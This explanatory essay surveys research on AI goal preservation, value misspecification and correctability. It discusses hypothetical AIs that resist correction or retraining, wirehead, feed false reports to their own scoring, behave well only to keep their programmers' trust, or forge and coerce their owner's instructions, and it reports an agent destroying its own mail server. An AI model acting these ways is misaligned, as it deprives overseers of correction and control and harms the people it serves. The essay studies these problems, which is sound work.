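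| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | keeps it |

The hedonistic agent accepts a replacement goal that it expects to give it a perfect score for ever. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is always an optimal choice for it, whatever its original goal. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep collecting that score, and might be hard to stop. They saw a risk of this in agents built by reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward.

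The ignorant agent rates the two options equally because it assumes that its chess playing will stay the same either way. It has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, so it could ruin itself by accident. Similarly, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer because it plans as though its actions can't affect the computer.

The realistic agent expects 0.5 from its next move and 0.1 from each later one, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. It declines the replacement because its altered self would be bad at chess. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it adopts later will do just as well by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified,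 which does not rule out other optimal policies that do harm.

The hedonistic agent violates the first premise of goal preservation because it does not judge changes by its present goals. The ignorant agent violates the second because it does not foresee that an altered self will act differently. An agent that satisfies both premises keeps its goals. This holds almost by definition, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledged, because they measure performance by the original utility function and the realistic agent is the one that maximises it. The theorem therefore gives designers a specification, but no evidence that a real system would meet it. It also assumes that the agent knows what its changes will do. A system that relies on proof has difficulty trusting even a successor with the same proof system, which is known as the Löbian obstacle.

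The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its score. The agent could leave its utility function unchanged and feed it false reports of wins.

A realistic agent whose first utility function is wrong will resist attempts to correct it. If the designers intend the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning, because it evaluates the future by its current function. It may also remove any tendency to try unfamiliar actions, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even when the agent needs it to correct false beliefs about the world.

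### How small errors can grow

No real agent always makes the best choice. One might hope that a nearly perfect agent would nearly preserve its goals, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this need not be true. They used the same model and considered an agent whose choices may fall short of the best possible total by up to a small amount ε. If the agent cannot modify itself, it stays within ε of the best total at every step. If it can, the loss measured at step t can be as large as

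$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, the agent multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so a large loss far in the future can count as a small one. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, out of a possible total of 10, the largest possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. For instance, an agent could start a chain of successors that behave perfectly through step 66 and then as badly as possible forever. Measured at step 1, that plan loses just under 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error.

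Errors in the agent's beliefs or utility function do not grow in this way. Suppose the agent always chooses the best action according to its own beliefs and utility function, but the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With the same discount factor, it can lose up to 0.2 of the possible 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, it can lose up to about 1.65, again at any step. A perfect optimiser preserves its slightly wrong utility function exactly, so goal preservation prevents a small initial error from getting worse.

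The exponential figure is a worst case, and the model used by Tětek and colleagues leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. The possible loss also grows more slowly when the discount factor is higher. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold instead of 22. If the designers cared as little about the distant future as the agent does, the loss would hardly matter to them. But they may have chosen a low discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, the agent has too little reason to protect its goals over the period that matters to them. The result undermines the assumption that a good first version and a small error rate are enough for a seed AI, which may go through many versions.

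### Goals that outgrow their origins

Everitt et al. and Tětek et al. both describe agents that have a utility function from the start. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thinks that no truly intelligent system would work that way. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* separates original goals, which someone gives the system, from derived goals, which the system forms from its existing goals and beliefs. He argues that derived goals routinely become independent of the goals they came from, a process he calls "goal alienation".

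The idea extends the work of the psychologist Gordon Allport, who described in 1937 how a means can become an end. The commuter in the earlier example takes her job to support her family. After some years she may enjoy the work for its own sake, and may stay late even when her family wants her home. Wang makes a similar point about art, music and games, which people now enjoy whatever purpose they originally served. He thinks many of the motives that distinguish people from other animals have moved far from their biological origins in this way.

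Wang built the same process into NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, his own design for a general AI. A goal that NARS derives from another becomes independent of its parent. It competes with all the other goals for attention, and it may outlast its parent or even work against it. Wang gives two reasons for this design. A system with limited memory and time can't keep track of where every goal came from and check back each time it acts. It also can't be sure that a derived goal is useless once its parent is gone, because other goals may need it or the parent may return.

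A designer could require the system to adopt only derived goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones. Wang replies that this would produce an ordinary computer program, which does only what people literally tell it to do. A system that must act on incomplete knowledge will sometimes adopt goal B as a step towards goal A, then find that achieving B has made A impossible.

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang debated the consequences with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Wang accepted that initial goals matter, but denied that they would always dominate a system's decisions. He therefore thought a safe AI would result mainly from education, by which he meant controlling its experience, especially early on. He compared demanding a safe design to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals. He did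 not promise that education would succeed, since nobody can control everything a system experiences.

Muehlhauser answered that experience would change an AI's instrumental goals (subgoals), but that an advanced AI would still have a reason to preserve its final goals. He quoted Bostrom, who had also limited the argument to final goals. Wang did not address the distinction, and the exchange ended soon after.

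The two sides disagree about whether one set of final goals always governs the system. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom assume that it does. On that assumption, subgoals have no value of their own, and the system uses its final goals to decide whether to accept a change to itself. In NARS, a derived goal has its own weight, and no goal permanently governs the system. Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, recommends that a general AI always have several separately specified goals, some of them vague and only partly achievable. The first premise of the preservation argument does not fit such a system well, because "the goals it has now" are a shifting mixture in which the original goals may have little weight.

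Human experience supports Wang's account of a mind with limited knowledge and time, but it is weaker evidence about a seed AI because people cannot inspect and rewrite their own motives. Bostrom suggests that people may let their final goals drift partly because they do not know precisely what those goals are. A program with access to its own code might know its goals better, and as it gained computing power it could check more of its derived goals against the goals they came from. This would fit Omohundro's view that self-improvement leads systems to clarify their goals.

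The two accounts could therefore both be right about the same system at different stages of its development. While the system is weak and its goals are poorly organized, derived goals could become independent of the goals they came from, as Wang describes. Once the system could foresee the effects of rewriting itself, it would begin to protect whichever goals were then dominant, and these might not be the ones its programmers had written. The programmers would need to check its goals again at that point, while it would still accept a correction.

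## Why a simple goal is hard to make safe

If a capable system will defend whatever goals it has, its programmers must get those goals right while it is still weak. One plan is to give the seed a single goal that seems too simple to get wrong. Several such goals came up in discussions around 2000, and each sounds harmless as long as you imagine a person pursuing it.

### Goals that fit in one sentence

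Yudkowsky's early plan was to leave the goal open. His seed AI would start with an "interim" goal: to find out what, if anything, is worth doing, and then do it. In a mailing-list message of September 2000, he recalled that he had once thought this sufficient and would have professed no other goals himself. The plan spares the programmers from settling ethical questions themselves. But it assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the answer much as it might discover a law of physics, and that people would be glad of what it found. If there is no answer, the AI would be searching for something that does not exist, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid harming people during the search.

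By the time he wrote the message, Yudkowsky had added default goals for the AI to adopt if life turned out to have no "meaning". Someone has to choose those defaults, so someone still has to answer the ethical question. The interim goal also needs a test for recognising an answer, and whatever passes that test becomes the AI's goal in practice. Yudkowsky was confident mainly because the AI's goal system would match his own abstract one. That is a weak reason, because a person searching for the meaning of life already has a conscience and many ordinary wishes that limit how he searches.

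A purely mathematical goal can also be unsafe. Yudkowsky discusses a scenario in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity. This could happen without malice if the AI's utility function gives 1 to any future with a correct solution and 0 to any other. If a computer the size of a building has a 90 percent chance of success and one the size of the Solar System has a 99 percent chance, their expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.99. The function gives no weight to the people killed. Finding a proof would not necessarily make the AI stop, since it could use more hardware to reduce the remaining chance of an error in the proof.

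Yudkowsky drew a fairly hopeful lesson from this story. The story alarms an audience because everyone present, including the sceptic who tells it, can see that the AI has behaved badly. People make that judgement using much mental machinery that the one-line goal leaves out. He thought that if an AI could fully understand that machinery, its designers might not have to settle for a compromise.

In a later version of the dialogue, the programmer tries another way to repair the AI that he told to love its mommy and daddy, and that planned to turn the universe into copies of him. He gives it the supergoal of maximising his satisfaction with its goal system. The AI drops the copying plan at once, because love is now only a subgoal, and one that fails to satisfy him. It then offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert whole galaxies into satisfied brains. He objects that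 the things he is satisfied with are what matter. The AI agrees that he is dissatisfied now, but points out that he won't be after the rewiring. His satisfaction was a good sign of a good goal system only while the AI couldn't produce it directly. Researchers call this kind of failure wireheading, in which a system changes the measure of success and neglects what the measure was for.

Other people proposed grander supergoals, such as "complexity". Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* describes how, when asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they answer that a superintelligence would see how complicated the relationship is and so encourage it. They stop looking for complicated things once they find one they already wanted. A system that really maximised complexity would keep looking for a more complicated use of the same matter. If it measured complexity by the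 length of the shortest description, a string of random digits could easily score higher than a family.

### Machines that learn to recognise happiness

Hibbard (2001), at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a more developed proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*. He argued that intelligent machines should love all humans. He rejected laws like Asimov's because laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. Learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, so he wanted to build in the right values. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones. The complex machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement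 when they were unhappy. They would also learn to predict future happiness, and could value measures such as health and wealth.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers of a simple goal. He warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. For example, if three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but if the third person dies, it rises to 8.5. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention where it is most needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest.

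In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected strongly, replying that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation and blamed him for the faults of an unrelated neural network.

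Yudkowsky answered the next day that the program is all there is to the AI, with no separate, sensible mind inside the machine that could inspect the program and reject a faulty one. A picture of a smile looks like a stupid mistake only by comparison with what the programmers intended, and the AI would search for whatever its own criterion rates highly. While the AI is young, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so the need to teach it that they don't count never comes up. Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles would far outweigh people's frowns.

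Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* gives the fuller argument. The training examples might include three smiles, marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. One rule that fits all of these examples counts only the smiles of living people, and another also counts molecular smiley faces. The examples don't favour either rule, because none of them shows a molecular smiley face.

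An enormous number of rules usually fit the same examples. A black-and-white picture three pixels wide and three high can take 2⁹, or 512, forms. If a teacher labels 100 of them, each of the other 412 could still have either label, which leaves 2⁴¹² possible rules. A learner chooses among them by its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. More examples help, but they can't cover situations that don't exist yet. As Yudkowsky points out, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach an AI whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder. No one was on life support then, so the question didn't affect how people told the living from the dead.

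Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. Present-day image models can easily tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of one. But Yudkowsky also objected that even if the AI's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's for every possible human face, it could get the most smiles by fixing people's faces in a permanent smile and making copies. The AI would seem to work well while it was weak, because pleasing people would then be its only way to produce smiles.

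In 2004 Hibbard revised the design so that the machine would keep learning what happiness was. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. Another would learn how to act, reinforced by happiness as the first set defined it. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise in the new design, since the system could fill the world with easily made objects that it classified as programmers agreeing that they saw happiness. Unlike the 2001 version, the revision lets people correct the machine about new cases. But the machine also decides who counts as a human, so an early mistake about that would affect whose agreement it sought afterwards.

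Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), makes a distinction that his first proposal lacked. In reinforcement learning research, the environment supplies the rewards as part of the problem the agent must solve, whereas for ethical AI, he writes, the utility function is part of the agent's definition and part of the solution. This rules out a goal of collecting whatever reward signal arrives, but someone must still decide what the utility function should contain.

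### The complexity of value

The failures above have a common explanation, which Yudkowsky named the complexity of value. One can set it out as an argument:

1. People value many different things, and most of them can't be derived from the others.
2. If a goal leaves one of these things out, it may give its highest rating to a future that people would find terrible.
3. The harder a system searches for the future its goal rates highest, the more likely it is to find one of this kind.
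4. A capable system with a simple goal is therefore likely to do great harm, even if it achieves exactly what the goal describes.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from looking at what people care about. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which includes happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. According to the article, nobody could encode the list in one page of the programming language Python, and many of the items would each need a long definition to separate their valuable forms from worthless ones. The article concedes that this is not a proof. A philosopher who believes that everything good is good because of one property, such as pleasure, would reject the premise, though a programmer would still have to define pleasure.

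The second premise concerns what can happen when a goal omits a value. If a goal left out people's dislike of repetition, the best future under that goal might consist of one perfect experience repeated for ever. If it left out consciousness, the best future might contain nobody who experienced anything. Not every error is disastrous. An error that is small for every outcome does little harm, as Tětek and colleagues showed. A missing value is dangerous because it produces a large error for some outcomes. The goal may closely match people's judgements of ordinary futures, which contain a reasonable amount of everything, but be badly wrong about the few that entirely lack what it omits.

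The third premise explains why such an error might go unnoticed for years. Suppose one plan in a million beats all ordinary plans by sacrificing something the goal fails to mention. A system that considers 100 plans at random has a 0.01 percent chance of finding one. If it later considers a million, with its goal unchanged, the chance is 63 percent, and at ten million it is almost certain to find one and choose it. The premise applies to systems that look for the best plan available, and a system that accepted the first adequate plan would run a much smaller risk.

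Yudkowsky points out that a human brain has a finite size, so some finite description covers all the judgements its owner would make. The difficulty is getting that description, or something close to it, into a machine. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers two approaches. Developers could give autonomous systems a broad set of values with rules for ranking them in any situation, or build artificial moral agents that share human values and reason from them. The paper judges moral agents technically unrealistic for now, and adds that even if someone built them, their values might still differ from ours. A broad set of values avoids the worst omissions of a one-line goal, but only if the ranking rules cover situations nobody has thought of.

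### What happens to a goal when physics changes

Even a goal with no ethical content can go wrong, because programmers have to state it in terms of some model of the world. A seed AI starts with a crude model and is supposed to replace it with better ones. The words of the goal may then no longer refer to anything.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems very clearly defined, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not atomic nuclei. The AI's world-model has an entry for each atom, with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the entries of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four others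 of type 6.

The AI then runs experiments whose results indivisible atoms can't easily explain. If it adopts a new model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, that model has no entries of type 6. The count is zero in every possible future, so the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another. If its design allows only models made of indivisible atoms, it must find one that fits the evidence. According to Arbital, the simplest such model would probably be a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours.

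A chemist facing the same discovery would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Nobody has a general formula that makes a machine take this step, and the step sometimes involves a choice. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The original goal does not settle whether it counts as carbon, because the people who wrote the goal had never heard of neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking how much a chimpanzee matters. People's concern for persons developed around whole human minds, so they have to make a value judgement to extend it to a creature with some of the parts of such a mind.

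Several ways around the problem fail. Programmers could define the goal by what the AI's camera shows, since camera readings keep their meaning whatever physics turns out to be true, but the AI would then do best by feeding the camera pictures of diamonds. They could tell the AI to ask them whenever it is unsure, but the AI would have to find them in its new model, and "programmer" may be as hard to translate as "carbon". They could also define the goal in terms of today's physics, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something more basic may underlie them. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* treats the problem as unsolved even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

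The problem would probably arise long before an AI discovered new physics. A practical system models wings when it designs an aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry, and it may change either representation whenever it finds a more efficient one, which a seed AI would do routinely.

### Translating a goal by matching predictions

An AI that changes its model of the world needs a rule for transferring its utility function to the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed and tested such a rule for small models. The rule matches each new state to the old states it behaves most like and gives it their utility.

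Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map φ sends each new state s to a probability distribution over old states r, so the translated utility is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r).$$

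To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map ψ that goes from old states to new ones. One can then predict the effect of an action in the new model by a detour: translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. Good maps make the detour agree with the new model's own prediction, and they work equally well in the other direction. They also preserve what the agent expects to observe. The method looks for the maps with the lowest total

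$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if two sets of predictions agree and grows as they diverge.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search from random starting points found several maps between the old and new cells, each better than any map close to it. The best map after ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth cell with the old third. It split the new middle cell between the old second and third cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

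The match can't be perfect, because four cells don't behave like five. Suppose the agent steps right from the new middle cell, which takes it to the fourth cell with certainty. On the detour through the old cells, it starts in the second or third with about equal probability and moves to the third or fourth. Translated back with de Blanc's numbers, this gives the new fourth cell a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, and the new right end almost 0.5. The goal still carries over as most people would expect. Only the new right end corresponds to the old one, so it gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0.

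The result is less clear if the goal was to stand in the old third cell. The same map then gives the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell 0.496, so the agent goes to the fourth. But the old third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor these are different cells, so if the programmers meant the cell two steps from the left end, the agent goes to the wrong one. The old model doesn't specify which they meant.

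In other cases, the method itself produces a tie. For example, an agent's model might have two rooms, A and B, one action that always takes the agent to the other room, and a sensor that gives the same reading in both. The goal is to be in A. The new model also has two rooms, X and Y, that work the same way. φ can match X with A and Y with B, or X with B and Y with A. Every prediction agrees either way, so the total is 0 for both. Under the first map the agent should try to be in X, but under the second it should try to be in Y. Splitting each room equally between the two raises the total to about 2.8 and makes the agent indifferent, so it no longer has a goal.

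Labels on the rooms would break the tie, but de Blanc required the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states. The two rooms differ in value but not in anything else the models can predict. The same problem would arise with a conscious person and an unconscious replica that behaved identically, and many people would care a great deal which one the AI preserved.

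De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and offered it to start a discussion. He suggested that in practice, before switching the agent on, programmers might define a utility function on one model they understood and have software translate it to every other model the agent might adopt. They could then check some translations in advance, but only between models they had thought to include. He also suggested studying how people cope, since they too revise their picture of the world and mostly go on caring about the same things.

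### Whether language models have answered the argument

These arguments assume that someone must spell out human values for a machine that knows little about people. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thinks people should change their minds as a result. He separates the task of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of getting an AI to pursue what the function rates highly. In his reading, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected both to be hard. Nate Soares of MIRI once showed an audience the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it a fairly realistic picture of AI.

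Barnett's evidence was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It answered ethical questions sensibly, and it usually did what a user meant even when the literal words allowed something else. An AI might understand human values and yet lie about them or stay silent, but Barnett stressed that GPT-4's judgements were visible, since developers could ask it about an outcome and read its answer. He expected that they could soon use a successor as an adequate "human value function".

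According to Barnett, MIRI usually replies that the difficulty was always making an AI care about human values, and that a system can understand a value without being motivated by it. MIRI's technical agenda compares this to people's relation to natural selection. People understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Barnett accepts the distinction. He never claimed that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value, only that specifying the function had turned out to be easier than MIRI's writings suggested.

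He has a good case on that narrower point, and MIRI researchers have conceded part of it. Rob Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early, before it could match people at science in general. Soares agreed that language models avoid one possible reason for worry, which is that humanity would be foreign to "a mathematically simple seed AI" with very little exposure to people. He did not recall anyone relying on that reason, though.

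A seed AI's safety depends a good deal on when it comes to understand what its programmers meant. In the older picture, it would understand only after it had become too powerful for them to correct, and it would still pursue the flawed goal they had written. Bensinger argued that programmers can't use the superintelligence's understanding to write the seed it grows from. With language models, much of the understanding comes while people are still in charge, so they can use it to help specify what they want.

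A model's ratings may still be unsafe for a much more capable system to maximise. In the earlier example, a rating function that is right about 999,999 plans in a million still fails if a system searches hard enough for the highest rating. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, because the early essays described the task as capturing the judgements a person would make. That may be a fair reading of the essays, but no one has tested people's judgements against a search of that kind either. Language models show that a very large network can learn human values from examples, not that those values are simple. Barnett himself takes the complexity argument to mean mainly that an AI must learn values rather than have them written in by hand.

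Present-day agents also sometimes miss what people obviously want. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent caught between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for someone else. It could have asked that person to change a password. Instead it destroyed its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner would no longer be able to use it either. The paper attributes this to a lack of common sense. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that good answers to ethical questions don't guarantee sensible actions.

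### Written goals and trained goals

Barnett later restated his argument with more emphasis on how developers give a system its goals. He recalls that around 2015, people who thought about AI safety commonly imagined that programmers would write a goal into the machine, perhaps as a utility function in a language such as Python, and that the machine would follow it exactly. Developers of language models instead start by training a network to predict text. They then have it produce answers or carry out tasks, score the results, and adjust its billions of numerical weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down a final goal for the network to maximise.

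This makes some of the old failures less likely. A trained system does not depend on a single sentence written by a programmer, and it learns from many examples of what people do and don't mean. It also has no equivalent of the type-6 entry, since whatever goals it has develop together with its concepts, at many levels of description. Its idea of a diamond draws on jewellery and geology as well as chemistry, so it might survive a revision of nuclear physics, much as a jeweller's idea of a diamond would.

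But now the scores may reward the wrong thing, and the system may also learn something other than what they reward. If people rate an assistant's answers, for instance, it might learn to be helpful or to please its raters, and both lead to the same behaviour as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. This is the problem of the three smiles again, and it affects trained goals more directly than written ones. The goal in Hibbard's 2001 design was already partly trained, since a machine learned to recognise happiness before engineers fixed the result in place. Much of the argument about that design therefore still applies.

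A trained goal is also harder to check. A programmer can read a written utility function and may notice what it leaves out, but the developers of a trained system have to infer its goals from its behaviour. The programmers in Arbital's diamond example face a similar difficulty, because they know exactly what a diamond is but can't find where the AI's model represents diamonds. A present-day agent's goals may also come from more than one party. *Agents of Chaos* notes that the company that provides an agent and the person who owns it both influence its decisions, and leaves open who is responsible when their values conflict.

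If such a system became able to redesign itself and began to protect its goals, it would protect whatever goals its training had produced. Good behaviour up to that point would be weak evidence that those goals were right. A comment under *Magical Categories* explains why, using Hibbard's machine as the example. Once the machine understood its situation, the few smiles it could get by pleasing its programmers would matter little to it compared with the vast number it could make later if they trusted it. Its main reason to behave well would be to keep their trust, and it might even tell them that it had understood what they meant by happiness.

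## Goals held as hypotheses that programmers can correct

The goals that programmers write or train into an AI will probably contain mistakes, and a capable AI will resist a correction if it expects the change to set back its current goals. That resistance depends on the AI treating those goals as correct by definition. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a design without this assumption, called external reference semantics. The AI treats its stated goal as an uncertain description of something outside itself, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about that thing. A correction then helps the AI learn what it was already trying to achieve.

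### Three ways to read a goal

Suppose the AI stores its goal in an entry labelled "Friendliness", which contains a description such as "fulfil people's requests and respect their choices". The AI could read the entry in three ways:

- Achieve whatever the entry says.
- Achieve this description.
- Achieve the thing outside the AI that this description approximates.

An AI that tries to achieve whatever description is in the entry can wirehead, meaning it can replace the description with something easier and count that as success. An AI that tries to achieve the present description won't do this, because rewriting the entry would not fulfil any more requests. But for the same reason it will reject an improved description from its programmers, as in the example of the three supergoals.

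An AI that aims at Friendliness itself, rather than at its stored entry for Friendliness, knows that editing the entry would not change Friendliness, just as changing its concept of the sky from blue to green would not change the sky. It can still learn that the entry is wrong, and it has a reason to find out.

Yudkowsky expected even an AI with little understanding of its own thoughts to learn this distinction for physical things. If it marks a hot stove as cool, it will predict a cool reading and get a hot one. Friendliness is harder because no instrument measures it. At first, almost all the AI's evidence about Friendliness comes from what the programmers say, so the design depends on how the AI interprets their words.

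### How much a programmer's word counts

In Yudkowsky's worked example, an AI is 90 percent confident that some action X is Friendly, and a programmer may or may not comment on it. The AI imagines 100,000 equally likely worlds. X is Friendly in 90,000 of them and unFriendly in the other 10,000. The AI also has estimates of how often the programmer would speak up and how often she would be wrong, which divide the worlds as follows:

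| What the programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

After the programmer speaks, the AI keeps only the worlds in which she would have said what she did. If she calls X Friendly, 72,100 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86 percent. If she calls X unFriendly, 9,009 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in only 9 of them, or 0.10 percent, so one sentence from her is enough to overturn the AI's initial confidence.

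The AI also learns from the programmer's silence. She stays silent in about 20 percent of the worlds where X is Friendly but in only 9 percent of those where it is not, because she is more likely to remark on a problem. That leaves 17,991 Friendly worlds out of 18,891, so the AI's confidence rises to 95.24 percent. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence of the numbers. It could be dangerous if the programmer is silent because she hasn't noticed what the AI is doing, since the AI's estimates would then no longer apply.

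### Why the AI would want to be corrected

Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right. Yudkowsky multiplies the two to get an 81 percent chance that the plan is really Friendly. This leaves out the chance that the description is wrong but the plan is Friendly by luck. Doubt about the description usually doesn't change which plan the AI chooses, because it lowers the value of every plan by the same proportion.

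Uncertainty about the description matters when a plan affects what the AI can learn. Suppose that programmers who can still speak to the AI will find and repair a wrong description nine times in ten. The chance that the AI ends up with the right description then rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that its plan is Friendly rises from 81 to about 89 percent. An AI that silenced its programmers would give up those 8 percentage points, and it can work this out without knowing what is wrong with the description.

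The AI thus accepts correction because it wants to be Friendly. Yudkowsky warned against giving it a separate goal of letting the programmers make changes, because it could satisfy that goal in ways nobody intended. The AI that wanted to maximise its programmer's satisfaction had a similar goal, and it offered to rewire his brain.

An AI may also accept correction too late. In another version of the "mommy and daddy" dialogue, the AI readily agrees to revise its goals, then apologises for having transformed the American Midwest during the conversation. In the last version it checks first, because a ten-second delay does very little harm compared with destroying the Midwest by mistake. Yudkowsky gave this AI extra safeguards and practice on earlier mistakes, so he did not expect uncertainty alone to make an AI careful.

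### When a probability is only a weight

A programmer could try to build this design by attaching a number to each possible goal and letting typed messages change the numbers. Yudkowsky warned that the result might only look like uncertainty, since "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The numbers could equally well be weights for how much the system wants each thing.

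For example, suppose a household robot is 90 percent sure that its owner wants the roof repaired and 10 percent sure that she wants the floor swept. It succeeds at roof repairs half the time and at sweeping every time. Repairing the roof is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and sweeping is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it should start on the roof. But the robot can also reach the keyboard and type "I want the floor swept" in its owner's name.

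If the numbers are real probabilities, the robot gains nothing by forging the message. It knows that it wrote the message itself, so it has learned nothing about what its owner wants, and sweeping is still worth 0.1. If the numbers are weights, and the robot scores the future by the weights it will have then, the forged message raises the weight on sweeping to nearly 1. Forging the message and sweeping the floor then scores almost 1, more than twice as much as honest work on the roof. The robot's real goal is now to get the message, so it might also threaten its owner until she types it herself.

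Both robots store the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 and change them when the owner types an instruction, so a programmer who tested them only with honest messages would see no difference. The robots differ in how they judge actions that would influence the messages. The robot with weights is a form of the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe.

### Predictable programmers

Even an AI with genuine probabilities needs a reason to think its programmers know what Friendliness is. A young AI gets that reason from the programmers themselves, who tell it that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted this circular reasoning because the claim may be true, but pointed out that it limits how far the AI can trust the programmers. If the AI learns enough about human nature to estimate a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers overstate everything, their assurances cannot raise its confidence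 above 99.8 percent, because overconfident programmers would give the same assurances.

Exaggerating their confidence doesn't help the programmers either. If they claim 99 percent confidence in each of 100 statements and only 95 prove true, the AI will learn to treat their "99 percent" as 95 percent. A deliberate lie about something basic could do far more damage, since the AI would have to doubt everything else it had learned from the same people, including its methods for detecting lies.

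Another limit arises as the AI learns to predict what the programmers will say. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic-control AI whose programmers have told it, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. The AI will probably expect the same for vehicle 4,145 before anyone mentions it. If a programmer then says, with only 0.001 percent confidence, that this vehicle should go at 39, the AI will still favour 40. Yudkowsky welcomes this slight independence because it could help an AI recognise its programmers' mistakes.

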